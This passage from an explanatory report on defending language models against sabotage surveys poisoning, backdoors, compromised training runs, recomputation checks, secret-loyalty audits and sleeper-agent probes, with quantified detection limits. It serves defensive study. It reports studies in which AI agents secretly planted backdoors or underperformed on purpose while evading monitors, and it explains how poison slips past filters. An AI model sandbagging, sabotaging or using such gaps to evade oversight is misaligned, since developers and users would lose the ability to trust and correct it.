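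Barrett and colleagues rate deliberate undermining as low to moderate in plausibility but rising, and the gradual loss of understanding as highly plausible where oversight is poor. These ratings are informed guesses, since the reviewers worked mainly from published documents and had little contact with DeepMind. They don't claim to have found a case of either problem.

This means a compromised test could still certify a clean fallback model. The company with the backdoored coding model should test its backup with evaluation code from before that model's release, or with code that people outside the affected teams have checked. Otherwise the evaluation code could be a weak point for both the deployed model and its fallback, even if their weights are unrelated.

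### How often separately built systems fail together

Software engineers once hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes, so that several programs written for the same task could outvote a faulty one. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simplified missile-defence problem, and the researchers ran each program on a million inputs.

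The programs were very reliable individually, and six never failed. Yet two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once. These shared failures were far more common than they would have been if the programs had failed independently. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and several programmers made mistakes in the same places even though they hadn't copied from each other.

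Language models have more in common than those programs did, because developers train them on overlapping data with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The average was 60% among 71 models on a Stanford leaderboard, compared with 33% for random guesses among the wrong options. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13%.

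Kim and colleagues found that models agreed more often when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after accounting for those shared features. The best models, which are the most attractive fallbacks for one another, therefore tend to make the most similar mistakes.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and finds that their forecasting errors are also correlated, at 0.74 to 0.82. Some correlation is unavoidable, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens. But human forecasters face the same problem, and the study cites typical correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 for them.

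These figures are not estimates of $\beta$. Two models can choose the same wrong answer because the question is misleading, even if no data was poisoned. Two models with quite different errors could also have learned the same backdoor from the same few hundred web pages, since a backdoor has no effect on ordinary questions.

Shared errors are more useful as a clue to a model's lineage, meaning the earlier models and data it was made from. Kim and colleagues found that two of Meta's Llama models, one apparently built on the other, gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, a model from the company Writer, did so 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A customer planning to use one as the backup for the other should ask both companies to explain the similarity.

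Models that make similar errors are also harder to use to check one another. When Kim and colleagues had a strong model grade weaker ones, it overrated them because it accepted wrong answers it would have given itself. The backdoor in the coding case inserts flaws that look like ordinary programming mistakes. A clean model checking the code may miss many of them because it makes similar mistakes itself.

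### The compiler attack and its remedy

Programmers faced a version of the successor problem long before language models. A compiler translates the source code people write into the machine code computers run, and an older version of a compiler usually translates the new one. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the computer scientist Ken Thompson explained how an attacker could exploit this.

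An attacker changes the compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program. A second change makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiles a new copy of itself. The attacker can then remove both changes from the source code, so anyone who reads it will find nothing wrong, but every compiler built with the tampered one will still contain them.

David A. Wheeler developed a remedy called diverse double-compiling, which he presented in 2005 and set out fully in his 2009 dissertation. It requires the suspect compiler's source code and a second, unrelated compiler:

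1. Translate the suspect compiler's source code with the unrelated compiler. The resulting program should behave like the suspect compiler, though its machine code will usually be different.
2. Use that program to translate the same source code again.
3. Compare the result, bit for bit, with the suspect compiler's machine code.

If the two match, the suspect compiler contains nothing that isn't in its source code. The unrelated compiler doesn't have to be trustworthy in general, as long as it doesn't contain the same attack. Wheeler showed that the method works on real software, including the widely used GNU C compiler.

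For a language model, the training data and code correspond to the source, training to the translation, and the weights to the machine code. The method fails at the third step, the comparison. Thousands of chips may add rounded numbers in a different order each time, and hardware failures interrupt each run at different points. These small differences grow, so two untampered runs usually end with different weights, and a mismatch doesn't prove tampering. The developer could compare how the two models behave instead, but an ordinary comparison wouldn't reveal a hidden backdoor.

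Being able to repeat a training run exactly would solve only part of the problem, because if the training data is poisoned, an exact repeat reproduces the backdoor. Wheeler's method proves that a program matches its source, but somebody still has to read the source. Engineers can do that for a compiler, whereas nobody can read trillions of words of training data.

Some of the remedy still applies. Developers can use it directly on the compilers that build their training software, because these are ordinary programs. They can also borrow the idea of using an unrelated tool when the deployed model has written training examples for a successor. A model with a different base could write the examples again, and Liu and colleagues' results give some reason to expect that few hidden traits would transfer. That model could be weaker than the one it replaces if the developer accepts some loss of quality.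 It could also introduce its own faults, and phantom transfer shows that a different base isn't always enough.

### Buying from several developers

Banerjee and Aarne propose that the US government buy models from several companies, which is the most direct way to reduce $\beta$. A hostile employee, a tampered training program or a swapped set of weights at one company probably wouldn't affect another company's model. The second company's model is also likely to be built on a different base model, which weakens subliminal transfer.

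The separation is less complete than the contracts suggest. Both companies collect text from the same web and may buy post-training data from the same suppliers. One may have trained its model on the other's outputs, or built its product on the other's base model. Customers can't rule these out by inspection, so they should ask about them before buying. They need to know at least which base model the product uses, which other models produced its training data, and when the developer finished collecting text from the web.

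Using a second model also adds to the risk of using a compromised one. With the illustrative values above, an organization that uses one model has a 1% chance that it is compromised. If the organization uses two models every day, the chance that at least one is compromised is $2p - P(\text{both})$, or about 1.8%. For sensitive work, it may be better to keep the second model on standby and practise with it on tasks where a hidden fault would do little damage.

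An older backup model can avoid a compromise that a current model from another company might share. In the coding case, a bank with a second company's model on standby would be protected against most of what an intruder could do inside the first company. It would still be exposed to the text planted in public code repositories, unless the second company's filters had caught it. An older release from the second company, trained on text collected before the operatives started planting, would also avoid that risk, though it would be somewhat less capable.

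## Detecting sabotage while a model is being trained

The sooner a developer notices sabotage, the less training it has to repeat. The best-known case of someone interfering with a company's training runs happened at ByteDance, a Chinese internet company, in 2024.

### The ByteDance intern

In October 2024, after rumours spread on Chinese social media, ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an advertising technology intern for "maliciously interfering" with the training of an AI model. The BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project* reports that the company said its commercial operations and large language models were unaffected. According to an internal notice of 5 November, reported by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 in *前字节实习生创办世界模型公司，估值已达2亿美元* (2026), the intern was unhappy with how his team shared out resources, and in June and July 2024 he wrote and altered code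 to attack a research project's training jobs, wasting resources.

The larger claims are allegations. Rumours put the damage at millions of dollars and more than 8,000 chips, but ByteDance called these figures "seriously exaggerated", according to NDTV's *TikTok Maker Bytedance Sues Intern For AI Breach, Seeks 9 Crore*. An anonymous commenter quoted by Futurism claimed that the sabotage lasted several months and ruined the team's research over that time.

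ByteDance then sued the intern, Tian Keyu, in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology (Xu, *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern Accused of AI Model Training*, 2024). The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit all his wages, according to 智东西's summary of an October 2026 Bloomberg report.

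Tian says he shut down another intern's program to free computing power for other researchers, and admits this was wrong. That is a much smaller act than tampering with a team's code over two months. Without the court's reasoning, a finding of breach of contract doesn't show which version the judges accepted.

The account of how colleagues noticed is also unconfirmed. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, in *實習生惡意攻擊且無悔意 字節跳動求償3600萬*, relays a Chinese press report that training results fluctuated and that an internal machine-learning team couldn't find the cause. The date of discovery isn't public, but the company dates the interference to June and July and the dismissal to August, so the dismissal came one to three months after the interference began.

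The investigation may have been hard because erratic results are normal in research. But even blatant sabotage can take hours to notice. In a separate Beijing case, described in 星島頭條's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026), an engineer ordered a server to delete another department's files and went home. Maintenance staff stopped the command 17 hours later, after it had erased 89 terabytes of training material and models. The engineer, who was sentenced to five years and ten months in prison, had used an old account on a cluster that his own department had been told to vacate about a month earlier. An alert on that login could have led staff to check the server before he deleted anything.

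### Warning signs during a run

Developers already collect most of the information needed to spot sabotage, because they use it to find ordinary faults. The table shows what each source can and can't reveal.

| Signal | What staff examine | Sabotage it can reveal | Sabotage it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss curve | The model's average error on each batch of data | Damaged weights, garbled data, badly chosen settings | Backdoors, and slow damage that resembles a weak design |
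| Gradient size | How strongly each batch pushes the weights | A sudden fault in one batch or calculation | Small changes spread over many batches |
| Smaller reference runs | Whether the large model learns as well as small ones predict | A steady loss of efficiency | A fault that also affected the small runs |
| Tests at each checkpoint | Scores on particular skills | Damage to one skill | Backdoors, and losses within the margin of error |
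| Access logs | Who opened or changed which files and jobs | Stolen or outdated accounts, unexplained changes | Harmful work by someone with a reason to be there |
| Code review | Each change before it enters the run | Unapproved or plainly harmful code | Bugs that look like honest mistakes |
| Planted bad samples | How many of them the data filters remove | A filter that is weak or that someone has disabled | Poison that doesn't resemble the samples |

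The loss is the number engineers watch most closely. For a language model, it measures how badly the model predicts each token, or piece of text, from the ones before it:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the batch and $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss falls quickly at first and then more slowly. Scrambled text or noise in the weights makes it jump.

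The training loss is an average, so it hardly responds to a small amount of poison. The 250 malicious documents in the Anthropic experiment contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Even if the loss on those tokens were five units higher than on the rest, which would be a very large gap, they would raise the average over the whole run by only 0.000008. The loss usually varies about a thousand times more than that from one batch to the next.

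The gradient is the list of weight adjustments that would most quickly reduce the loss on a batch, and its size shows how strongly that batch pushes the weights. A corrupted batch can produce a very large gradient before its effect on the loss is clear. Training software usually caps the gradient's size to limit the damage, so engineers should log the size before applying the cap.

A run that is merely worse than it should be is harder to recognize. Developers can train a series of small models, fit a curve to their losses and extend it to predict the large model's loss. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI says it predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. If a large model's loss is higher than predicted, something may be wrong with its training.

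The prediction has to be very precise to be useful against sabotage. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss fell roughly in proportion to $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is the computing power used in training. On that fit, a loss 1% above the prediction corresponds to

$$\frac{C_{\text{effective}}}{C} = 1.01^{-1/0.05} \approx 0.82$$

A model whose loss is 1% above its forecast is only as good as one trained with 18% less computing power. A saboteur could therefore waste nearly a fifth of an expensive run while keeping the loss within 1% of its forecast. If the small models used to make the forecast were trained with the same tampered code, the forecast would be too pessimistic, and the large model might show no shortfall. Engineers should occasionally repeat an old reference run with the current code, since a different result would suggest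 a problem in the code.

Tests at each checkpoint can reveal damage that does not show up in the average loss, such as a failure to keep improving at chemistry, but they also have sampling error. If a model answers 70% of 1,000 questions correctly, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points. Two checkpoints would have to differ by about four points before chance became an unlikely explanation, or somewhat less if they answer the same questions. With 10,000 questions, a difference of a little over one point would be enough.

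Logs and code review can catch sabotage that has had no visible effect on the model. They can also show when the tampering began, which a loss curve often can't. Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs, since an administrator who can alter a training job may also be able to delete the record of the change. Someone should also check that running jobs match the approved code, because reviewers never see changes made directly on the cluster.

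AI agents now write much of the code that reviewers have to read. In *CTRL-ALT-DECEIT* (2025), Ward, van der Weij and colleagues asked agents to complete realistic machine-learning tasks while secretly planting backdoors or making the resulting models fail on new data. Other language models monitored the work. The agents made meaningful progress on the sabotage. The monitors were good at detecting sabotaged code but had more trouble detecting deliberate underperformance, and the researchers doubted that monitoring was reliable enough for high-stakes work.

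Agents can also tamper with more than code. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues warn in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) that a rogue employee or model could corrupt AI-written training data, the tasks used in reinforcement learning (training by reward), or the AI graders that score the results. A corrupted grader is a particular problem because developers may also use it to test each checkpoint, in which case the model would learn the wrong behaviour and still score well on the tests.

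Delaney and colleagues want developers to report how many people have each level of access and how they monitor those people. They recommend giving regulators the details on insider threats confidentially, because a public description could help an insider avoid detection. Engineers inside the company who can see the monitoring screens know how large an anomaly has to be before anyone investigates, so the security team should also keep some of its checks secret from the people running the training run.

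Staff can test a filter for poisoned data by planting harmless documents with features it should catch, counting how many get through, and removing those before training. If the filter catches all 300 planted documents, the team can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1% of documents of that kind. But at a 1% miss rate, an attacker who planted 25,000 such documents would get about 250 through. The operatives in the coding case wrote their text to suit the filter, so it would have been much more likely to pass than the planted documents.

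### How often runs fail innocently

A security team can't treat every anomaly as an attack, because large training runs often go wrong. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in Meta's training of Llama 3 405B, or about one every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78% of them, and software bugs caused about 13%.

Most of those failures stopped the job and so were noticed. Silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error, looks much more like sabotage. Meta attributed only six of its interruptions to such corruption, but that count excludes any that went undetected. Google's first *Gemini* report (2023) said that such errors could be expected to affect training every week or two.

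*Gemini 2.5* (2025) gives more precise figures. Google's training system automatically repeated any step with suspicious measurements. This happened on about 0.25% of steps, and about 6% of the repeats revealed real hardware corruption. At those rates, a run of a million steps would produce about 2,500 alarms, about 150 of them from real hardware faults. A saboteur who triggered 20 more alarms would raise the total by less than 1%.

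Silent hardware errors can also do the same kind of damage as an attacker. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared training on healthy machines with training on machines that a cloud provider had removed from service for giving wrong results. Most of the errors changed the gradients only slightly, but the faulty machines produced models with different final weights, and some caused sudden jumps in the loss.

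Engineers can narrow down the cause of a suspicious step by repeating it on other chips. If the result changes, the original hardware was probably at fault. If it doesn't, the cause is more likely to be in the data, the code or the saved weights, which a saboteur would usually target. Ordinary bugs can also produce the same result on other chips, so engineers still have to find out who made the change and why.

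*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a similar process. When hardware checks don't explain a failure, the system can undo recent code changes and try again, then rerun the job on different groups of machines to isolate a faulty one. The paper reports that a three-month job on 9,600 chips spent 97% of its time on productive training. The system is designed to handle accidental faults, but undoing recent code changes would also remove some kinds of tampering. If the job then recovers, the team should examine the changes that were undone before moving on, because automatic repair can hide an attack.

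### Checking a run by repeating parts of it

Google's system repeats steps that look wrong. A careful saboteur would make changes that look normal, so a developer may also want to repeat steps that gave no sign of trouble. One step of training can be written as

$$\theta_{t+1} = F(\theta_t, b_t, s_t)$$

where $\theta_t$ is the training state (the weights and the optimizer's running averages), $b_t$ is the batch of data and $s_t$ is the random seed, the number that fixes every random choice in the step. The function $F$ is the training code. Given these inputs, a checker can calculate $\theta_{t+1}$ and compare it with the state that the run saved.

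In practice the checker repeats a segment of many steps at a time:

1. The training system saves the state at the start and end of each segment, and logs the order of the data, the seeds and the version of the code.
2. It sends a hash of each record to storage that the training staff can't change.
3. After a segment ends, the checker picks segments at random, loads their starting states and repeats the steps on separate machines.
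4. The checker compares each result with the saved end state and investigates any difference too large for rounding errors to explain.

The second step stops a saboteur from rewriting the log to match the altered weights. The hashes also let a checker confirm, without repeating any training, that each segment starts from exactly the state in which the previous one ended. If someone swaps the weights between two segments, the hashes won't match.

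Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed a version of this in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) for a different purpose, which was to let a model's owner prove they had trained it if a thief claimed it. The owner keeps a record of intermediate weights and data, and a verifier repeats the training steps that changed the weights most. A thief who has only the final weights should need as much computation to invent a convincing record as to train a model.

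Researchers soon found ways to fake the record. In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2022), Zhang, Liu and colleagues produced false records that passed verification and took less work to produce than real training. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), Fang, Jia and colleagues, including several of the original proposers, exploited two weaknesses in the method. The verifier checked only the largest updates, so a cheat could do those honestly and fake the rest. It also had to accept small differences, so sufficiently small false steps could pass.

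A developer checking its own run knows that the training took place and controls the machines that write the log, so it doesn't have to worry about a thief inventing an entire history. But both weaknesses would also help a saboteur inside the company. The checker should therefore choose segments at random, after the training system has committed to its records, and keep the permitted difference as small as possible.

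Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud addressed some of the attacks in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). Their method makes the trainer commit to a random seed in advance, so it can't try many starting points or data orders and keep the most convenient one. Data order matters because an attacker could slow learning, or even plant a backdoor, by changing only the order of clean examples, as Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues showed in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021).

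Choi and colleagues also use the fact that a model temporarily memorizes the data it has just seen. A checkpoint should do slightly better on the batches it has reportedly just trained on than on similar data it hasn't reached. If it doesn't, the log is probably false. This test needs no retraining, and combined with their other methods, it caught every proof-of-learning attack known at the time. But the test works best on sizeable blocks of data, and a few hundred extra documents scattered through a run probably wouldn't change the result.

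### Rounding errors and storage

Different types of chip add rounded numbers in different orders, so even an honest repeat of the training may not match the original exactly. The checker has to allow for these differences, and a saboteur could hide changes small enough to pass as one of them.

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) removed the differences in results between chips on a small scale. Their trainer calculates at a higher precision than the model needs and then rounds. When a number is close to the boundary between two rounded values, the trainer records which way it was rounded, and the checker rounds it the same way. The method gave identical results on three types of NVIDIA chip. The largest model tested had 117 million parameters, about one three-thousandth the size of Llama 3 405B.

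Another approach, described in *Verde* (2025) by Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, is software that makes different chips produce identical results by doing arithmetic operations in the same order. *Verde* uses it to settle disputes between companies that have run the same training job. A referee compares hashes of the two runs at the halfway point, then keeps halving the disputed part until it finds the first step where they differ. For a million steps, this takes about 20 comparisons. A developer could use the same search to find when the tampering began, but would first have to pay for a complete second run.

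Post-training is harder to check by rerunning it, because the model often writes its own training examples and may write different ones the second time. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent the same prompt to a Qwen model 1,000 times with random sampling turned off. They got 80 different answers, mainly because the calculation depended on how many other requests the server was handling. After they rewrote the relevant operations, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a separate speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26. A developer can avoid this slowdown by logging every answer and having the checker reuse the logged answers. The checker can then verify how the model learned from the answers, but not that the right model wrote them.

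Recording a training run also takes a lot of storage, which is why Banerjee and Aarne doubt that developers could record every step. For Llama 3 405B, one saved state takes up about 4.9 terabytes, at 12 bytes per parameter for the weights and optimizer. Meta planned the run for 1.2 million steps, so saving the state at every step would require about 5.8 million terabytes, more than 20 times the capacity of the storage system that Meta describes.

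Saving the state every 120 steps would divide the run into 10,000 segments and reduce the total to about 49,000 terabytes, roughly a fifth of that system. The developer could save less often, but each check would then take more computing time because it would repeat a longer segment. If the arithmetic is exactly repeatable, the developer can also keep only a hash of most states and recalculate from the nearest full copy when it needs to check one.

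### How many segments to check

Suppose a run has $N$ segments and a saboteur alters $m$ of them. The checker repeats $k$ segments chosen at random. Each altered segment has a chance of $k/N$ of being among them, so the chance of catching at least one is about

$$P(\text{catch}) \approx 1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right)^m$$

The formula is approximate because it treats the altered segments as if the checker selected each one independently. With $N = 10{,}000$ and $m = 20$, checking 200 segments gives

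$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{20} \approx 0.33$$

The checker must examine about 1,400 segments, or 14% of the run, to have a 95% chance of catching the saboteur. This number depends heavily on how much the saboteur altered.

| Altered segments out of 10,000 | Chance of a catch with 200 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 9,500 |
| 5 | 10% | About 4,500 |
| 20 | 33% | About 1,400 |
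| 200 | 98% | About 150 |

Random checks are good at finding sabotage that slows down a run, because the saboteur has to keep interfering for the damage to add up. They are poor at finding a single well-placed change. To catch one, the developer could divide its checks between random segments and segments with odd measurements, unusual logins or recent code changes.

These figures assume that the checker recognizes every altered segment it reruns. If half the alterations are small enough to pass as rounding errors, the chance of catching 20 altered segments with 200 checks falls from 33% to about 18%. Exact arithmetic therefore improves detection as well as saving storage.

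Meta used about 31 million chip-hours to train Llama 3 405B. Repeating 2% of that would take about 600,000 chip-hours, and 14% would take over four million. The smaller amount is about twice what *Checkmate* estimates the run lost to checkpointing and restarts, so a large developer could probably spare it. The larger amount would be hard to justify for every run, though perhaps not for a model that a government planned to use in weapons or intelligence work.

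Checking during the run is better than checking at the end because it shortens the detection delay. On 16,384 chips, each of the 10,000 segments would last about 11 minutes. If the checker repeats a random 2% of segments as they finish, and a saboteur alters every segment from some point on, the checker will reach an altered one after an average of 50 segments, or about nine hours. If the saboteur alters one segment in ten, the average rises to about four days. Both delays are much shorter than the one to three months between the start of the interference at ByteDance and the intern's dismissal, though a small research project might not have had the machines or logs for such checks.

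### When the run was faithful to poisoned data

Recomputation checks whether the saved weights follow from the logged data, seeds and code, so a run trained on poisoned data passes if the data was logged and used as recorded. The backdoored coding model would pass on all 10,000 segments because the operatives planted their text before the run began and nobody interfered with the run itself.

The checker can compare the logged data with the dataset that the developer approved, which would reveal documents that an insider added later. This comparison can't show whether the developer should have approved the dataset. Determining that requires filters for poisoned data and audits of the finished model.

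Tampered code raises the same difficulty, because a checker that runs the saboteur's version of the training software will reproduce the saboteur's results. The checker should build its own copy from the reviewed source code, on machines that the training staff don't control. This would expose changes made directly on the cluster, but it would miss harmful changes that reviewers had approved and those introduced by a compromised compiler used for both builds.

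A clean result still helps investigators. If the developer later finds a backdoor in a model whose segments all passed, it can focus on the data and the approved code instead of searching for an intruder who altered the weights. Once researchers know what the poisoned text looks like, they can search the log for the first batch that contained it and use that batch's date to choose where to restart training.

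## Detecting a hidden compromise in a finished model

The backdoored coding model would pass every check on its training run, so its developer has to find the backdoor in the finished model. Ordinary tests are unreliable for this because they may never include the trigger.

Suppose that one test question in 10,000 happens to contain the trigger. The chance that a set of 5,000 questions never sets off the backdoor is then

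$$(1 - 0.0001)^{5000} \approx 0.61$$

If the trigger does turn up once, the model gives one bad answer in 5,000, which looks like an ordinary mistake.

The coding model's trigger is more common, since plenty of test tasks contain signs of American software. Its backdoor stays hidden because the flaws are subtle and fairly infrequent. Suppose 2% of the model's programs normally contain a security flaw, and 2.5% do when the signs are present. Evaluators would need about 14,000 tasks of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to think of comparing American software with other software.

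### How little poison is enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment with 250 poisoned documents in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack.

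The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't dilute the poison enough to matter. Similarly, when the team fine-tuned a Llama model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, using 100,000 clean examples instead of 1,000 made little difference. The backdoored model did about as well on standard benchmarks as one trained without poison.

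Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because it is easy to measure in a base model. They didn't test whether the backdoor survives realistic post-training. In a separate experiment, they gave a model a backdoor that made it switch from English to German, and the effect slowly faded as they continued training on clean data.

More complex behaviour may also need more poisoned data. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned a model to answer a fixed phrase with a fixed sentence, and it did so every time after fewer than 900 examples. A secret loyalty trained on a file of about 60,000 conversations still appeared only 70% of the time. The figure of 250 therefore applies to a crude backdoor in a fairly small base model, and the coding model's backdoor would probably take more.

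### What a data filter would have to achieve

Banerjee and Aarne work out how good a filter would have to be to keep 250 documents out of a much larger model. If $M$ poisoned tokens are enough to create a backdoor and the filter catches a share $r$ of them, the attacker has to get

$$P = \frac{M}{1-r}$$

poisoned tokens into the unfiltered data. They assume 1,150 tokens per document, so $M$ is about 287,000. A filter that catches 99.9% of the poison then fails if about 287 million poisoned tokens enter the corpus. For a model with five trillion parameters and 100 trillion training tokens, that is 0.00029% of the data. At 99%, the attacker needs only 29 million tokens.

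Souly and colleagues give a higher average of 1,680 tokens per document, which raises the first figure to 420 million. Either way, the attacker needs about 250,000 documents to get past the better filter. A language model could write that many, though getting them onto sites the developer collects from would be harder. The calculation assumes that 250 documents would still be enough for a model nearly 400 times larger than any in the experiment, which nobody has shown. It also assumes that the filter misses documents at random, which it wouldn't in the coding case.

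The calculation also leaves out false alarms, as Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) ran two filters on a clean fine-tuning dataset. A filter for unusual word frequencies wrongly flagged 3.6% of the examples, and an AI judge wrongly flagged 7.8%. The table applies these rates, and a much lower rate of 0.1%, to the 100-trillion-token corpus, assuming that the filter catches nearly all of 287 million poisoned tokens.

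| False-alarm rate | Clean tokens flagged | Clean tokens flagged for each poisoned one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 billion | About 350 |
| 3.6% | 3.6 trillion | About 12,500 |
| 7.8% | 7.8 trillion | About 27,000 |

Nobody could review that much text by hand, so the developer would have to discard it. Losing a random 4% of the corpus might do little harm, but false alarms tend to cluster in particular kinds of text. On the poisoned datasets, the word-frequency filter reacted to features such as code-block formatting, and the developer of a coding model needs to keep text that contains code.

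### Poison that filters don't recognize

Phantom transfer is even harder to filter, because each poisoned example looks harmless. Draganov and colleagues told a model to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism, while writing concise answers to ordinary prompts. They then removed every answer that visibly referred to the target. Models trained on the remaining answers still tended to name the target as their favourite.

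The attack survived 11 defences. In the main comparison, no filter caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same share as such filters flag in clean data. Having another model rewrite every answer helped somewhat. GPT-4.1 then named Catholicism as its favourite religion 44% of the time, compared with 64% when the researchers removed a random tenth of the data instead. A classifier trained on real samples of the poison stopped only one of the four attacks the researchers tried it on.

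However, most of these datasets contained only poisoned examples, and the attack's success depended on the poisoned share of the data, unlike in the 250-document experiment. An attacker would struggle to poison a large share of a web-sized corpus, so a small fine-tuning dataset from a single supplier is a more plausible target.

Inductive backdoors cause a different problem for filters. Banerjee and Aarne explain that the model works out both the trigger and the malicious behaviour by generalizing from its training data, so neither has to appear there. They knew of no technique for detecting such backdoors. Draganov and colleagues report that an AI judge caught all the poisoned examples in two datasets from the original research on inductive backdoors, with almost no false alarms. But they had told the judge what the attack was, which a real defender wouldn't know.

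### Testing the model's behaviour

If poison may have got through the filters, the developer has to audit the model itself. In a black-box audit, the auditor sees only the model's answers. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested the audit that Anthropic uses before releasing a model. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and raised no alarm about two harmless ones. Three successes are weak evidence, since an audit that catches only 37% of saboteurs would catch three out of three about 5% of the time. The researchers also hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

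Lamerton and Roger tested audits on models with hidden misbehaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen models of three sizes to be secretly loyal to a particular politician. If a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help that politician, the model encouraged the user, even towards violence. Otherwise it behaved like a normal assistant. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to activate it, at every model size. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations without the activating conditions, and in at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

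They then audited the models with five techniques, such as asking directly about loyalties or writing the start of an incriminating answer for the model to finish. They ran 150 conversations with each model at each of five levels of auditor knowledge. The table shows the share of conversations that revealed the loyalty.

| What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
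| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The activating conditions, but not the principal | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The principal, but not the activating conditions | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

Knowing whom a model was secretly loyal to helped more than knowing what activated the loyalty, so investigators should start by asking who would benefit from a compromise. The untrained version of each model never showed such a loyalty in these tests.

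Petri, an automated auditing agent, also gave the loyal models scores largely indistinguishable from those of ordinary models until it knew both the principal and the conditions. With both, it brought out the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of the 20 runs for each model. But the smallest untrained model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its runs, so a few suspicious answers are weak evidence of a hidden loyalty.

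Comparisons with other possible principals are more informative. When Lamerton and Roger repeated the five-technique audit on the 7-billion-parameter model with full information, 18% of conversations revealed a loyalty to the real principal. The rate was 4% to 8% when they substituted the names of four other politicians. This comparison can confirm a suspicion, but searching for an unknown principal this way takes many more audits. Testing 50 possible principals under 50 possible conditions, with 20 runs each, would take 50,000 audits.

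Draganov and colleagues likewise found that audits did worse when the unwanted behaviour depended on a trigger. When models favoured Ronald Reagan without a trigger, an AI judge flagged that "something is off" in every direct-questioning test, but it also flagged a clean model in 30% of tests. Direct questioning was much less effective on models that favoured Catholicism only when a prompt mentioned Reagan.

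### Looking inside the model

A developer that has the weights can also examine the activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a prompt. A linear probe turns them into a single score:

$$s(x) = w \cdot h(x) + b$$

Here $h(x)$ is the list of activations for prompt $x$, and $w$ and $b$ are numbers chosen to separate two kinds of example. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built probes to detect when deliberately backdoored models were about to misbehave. The team built these probes from pairs of examples, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered once with yes and once with no. The pairs contained no information about the trigger or the malicious behaviour.

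The probes had an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a probe would score a randomly chosen prompt that led to misbehaviour higher than one that didn't more than 99% of the time. But the probe responds when the model is about to misbehave, so an auditor who never uses the trigger won't see a high score. Probes may therefore be more useful for monitoring a model in service, where users or attackers supply the triggers. Even then, if one request in a million activates the backdoor and the probe wrongly flags 1% of the others, staff would face about 10,000 false alarms for each real one.

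In later tests, however, probes didn't generalize to models that had learned to mislead people as a side effect of ordinary training. Deliberately backdoored models may simply be easier to catch. Lamerton and Roger consider it an open question whether probes would work on models trained to resist detection, and they didn't try probes on their own loyal models. They do cite an earlier blind exercise in which tools for interpreting activations helped auditors recover a hidden objective that direct questioning never revealed under realistic conditions.

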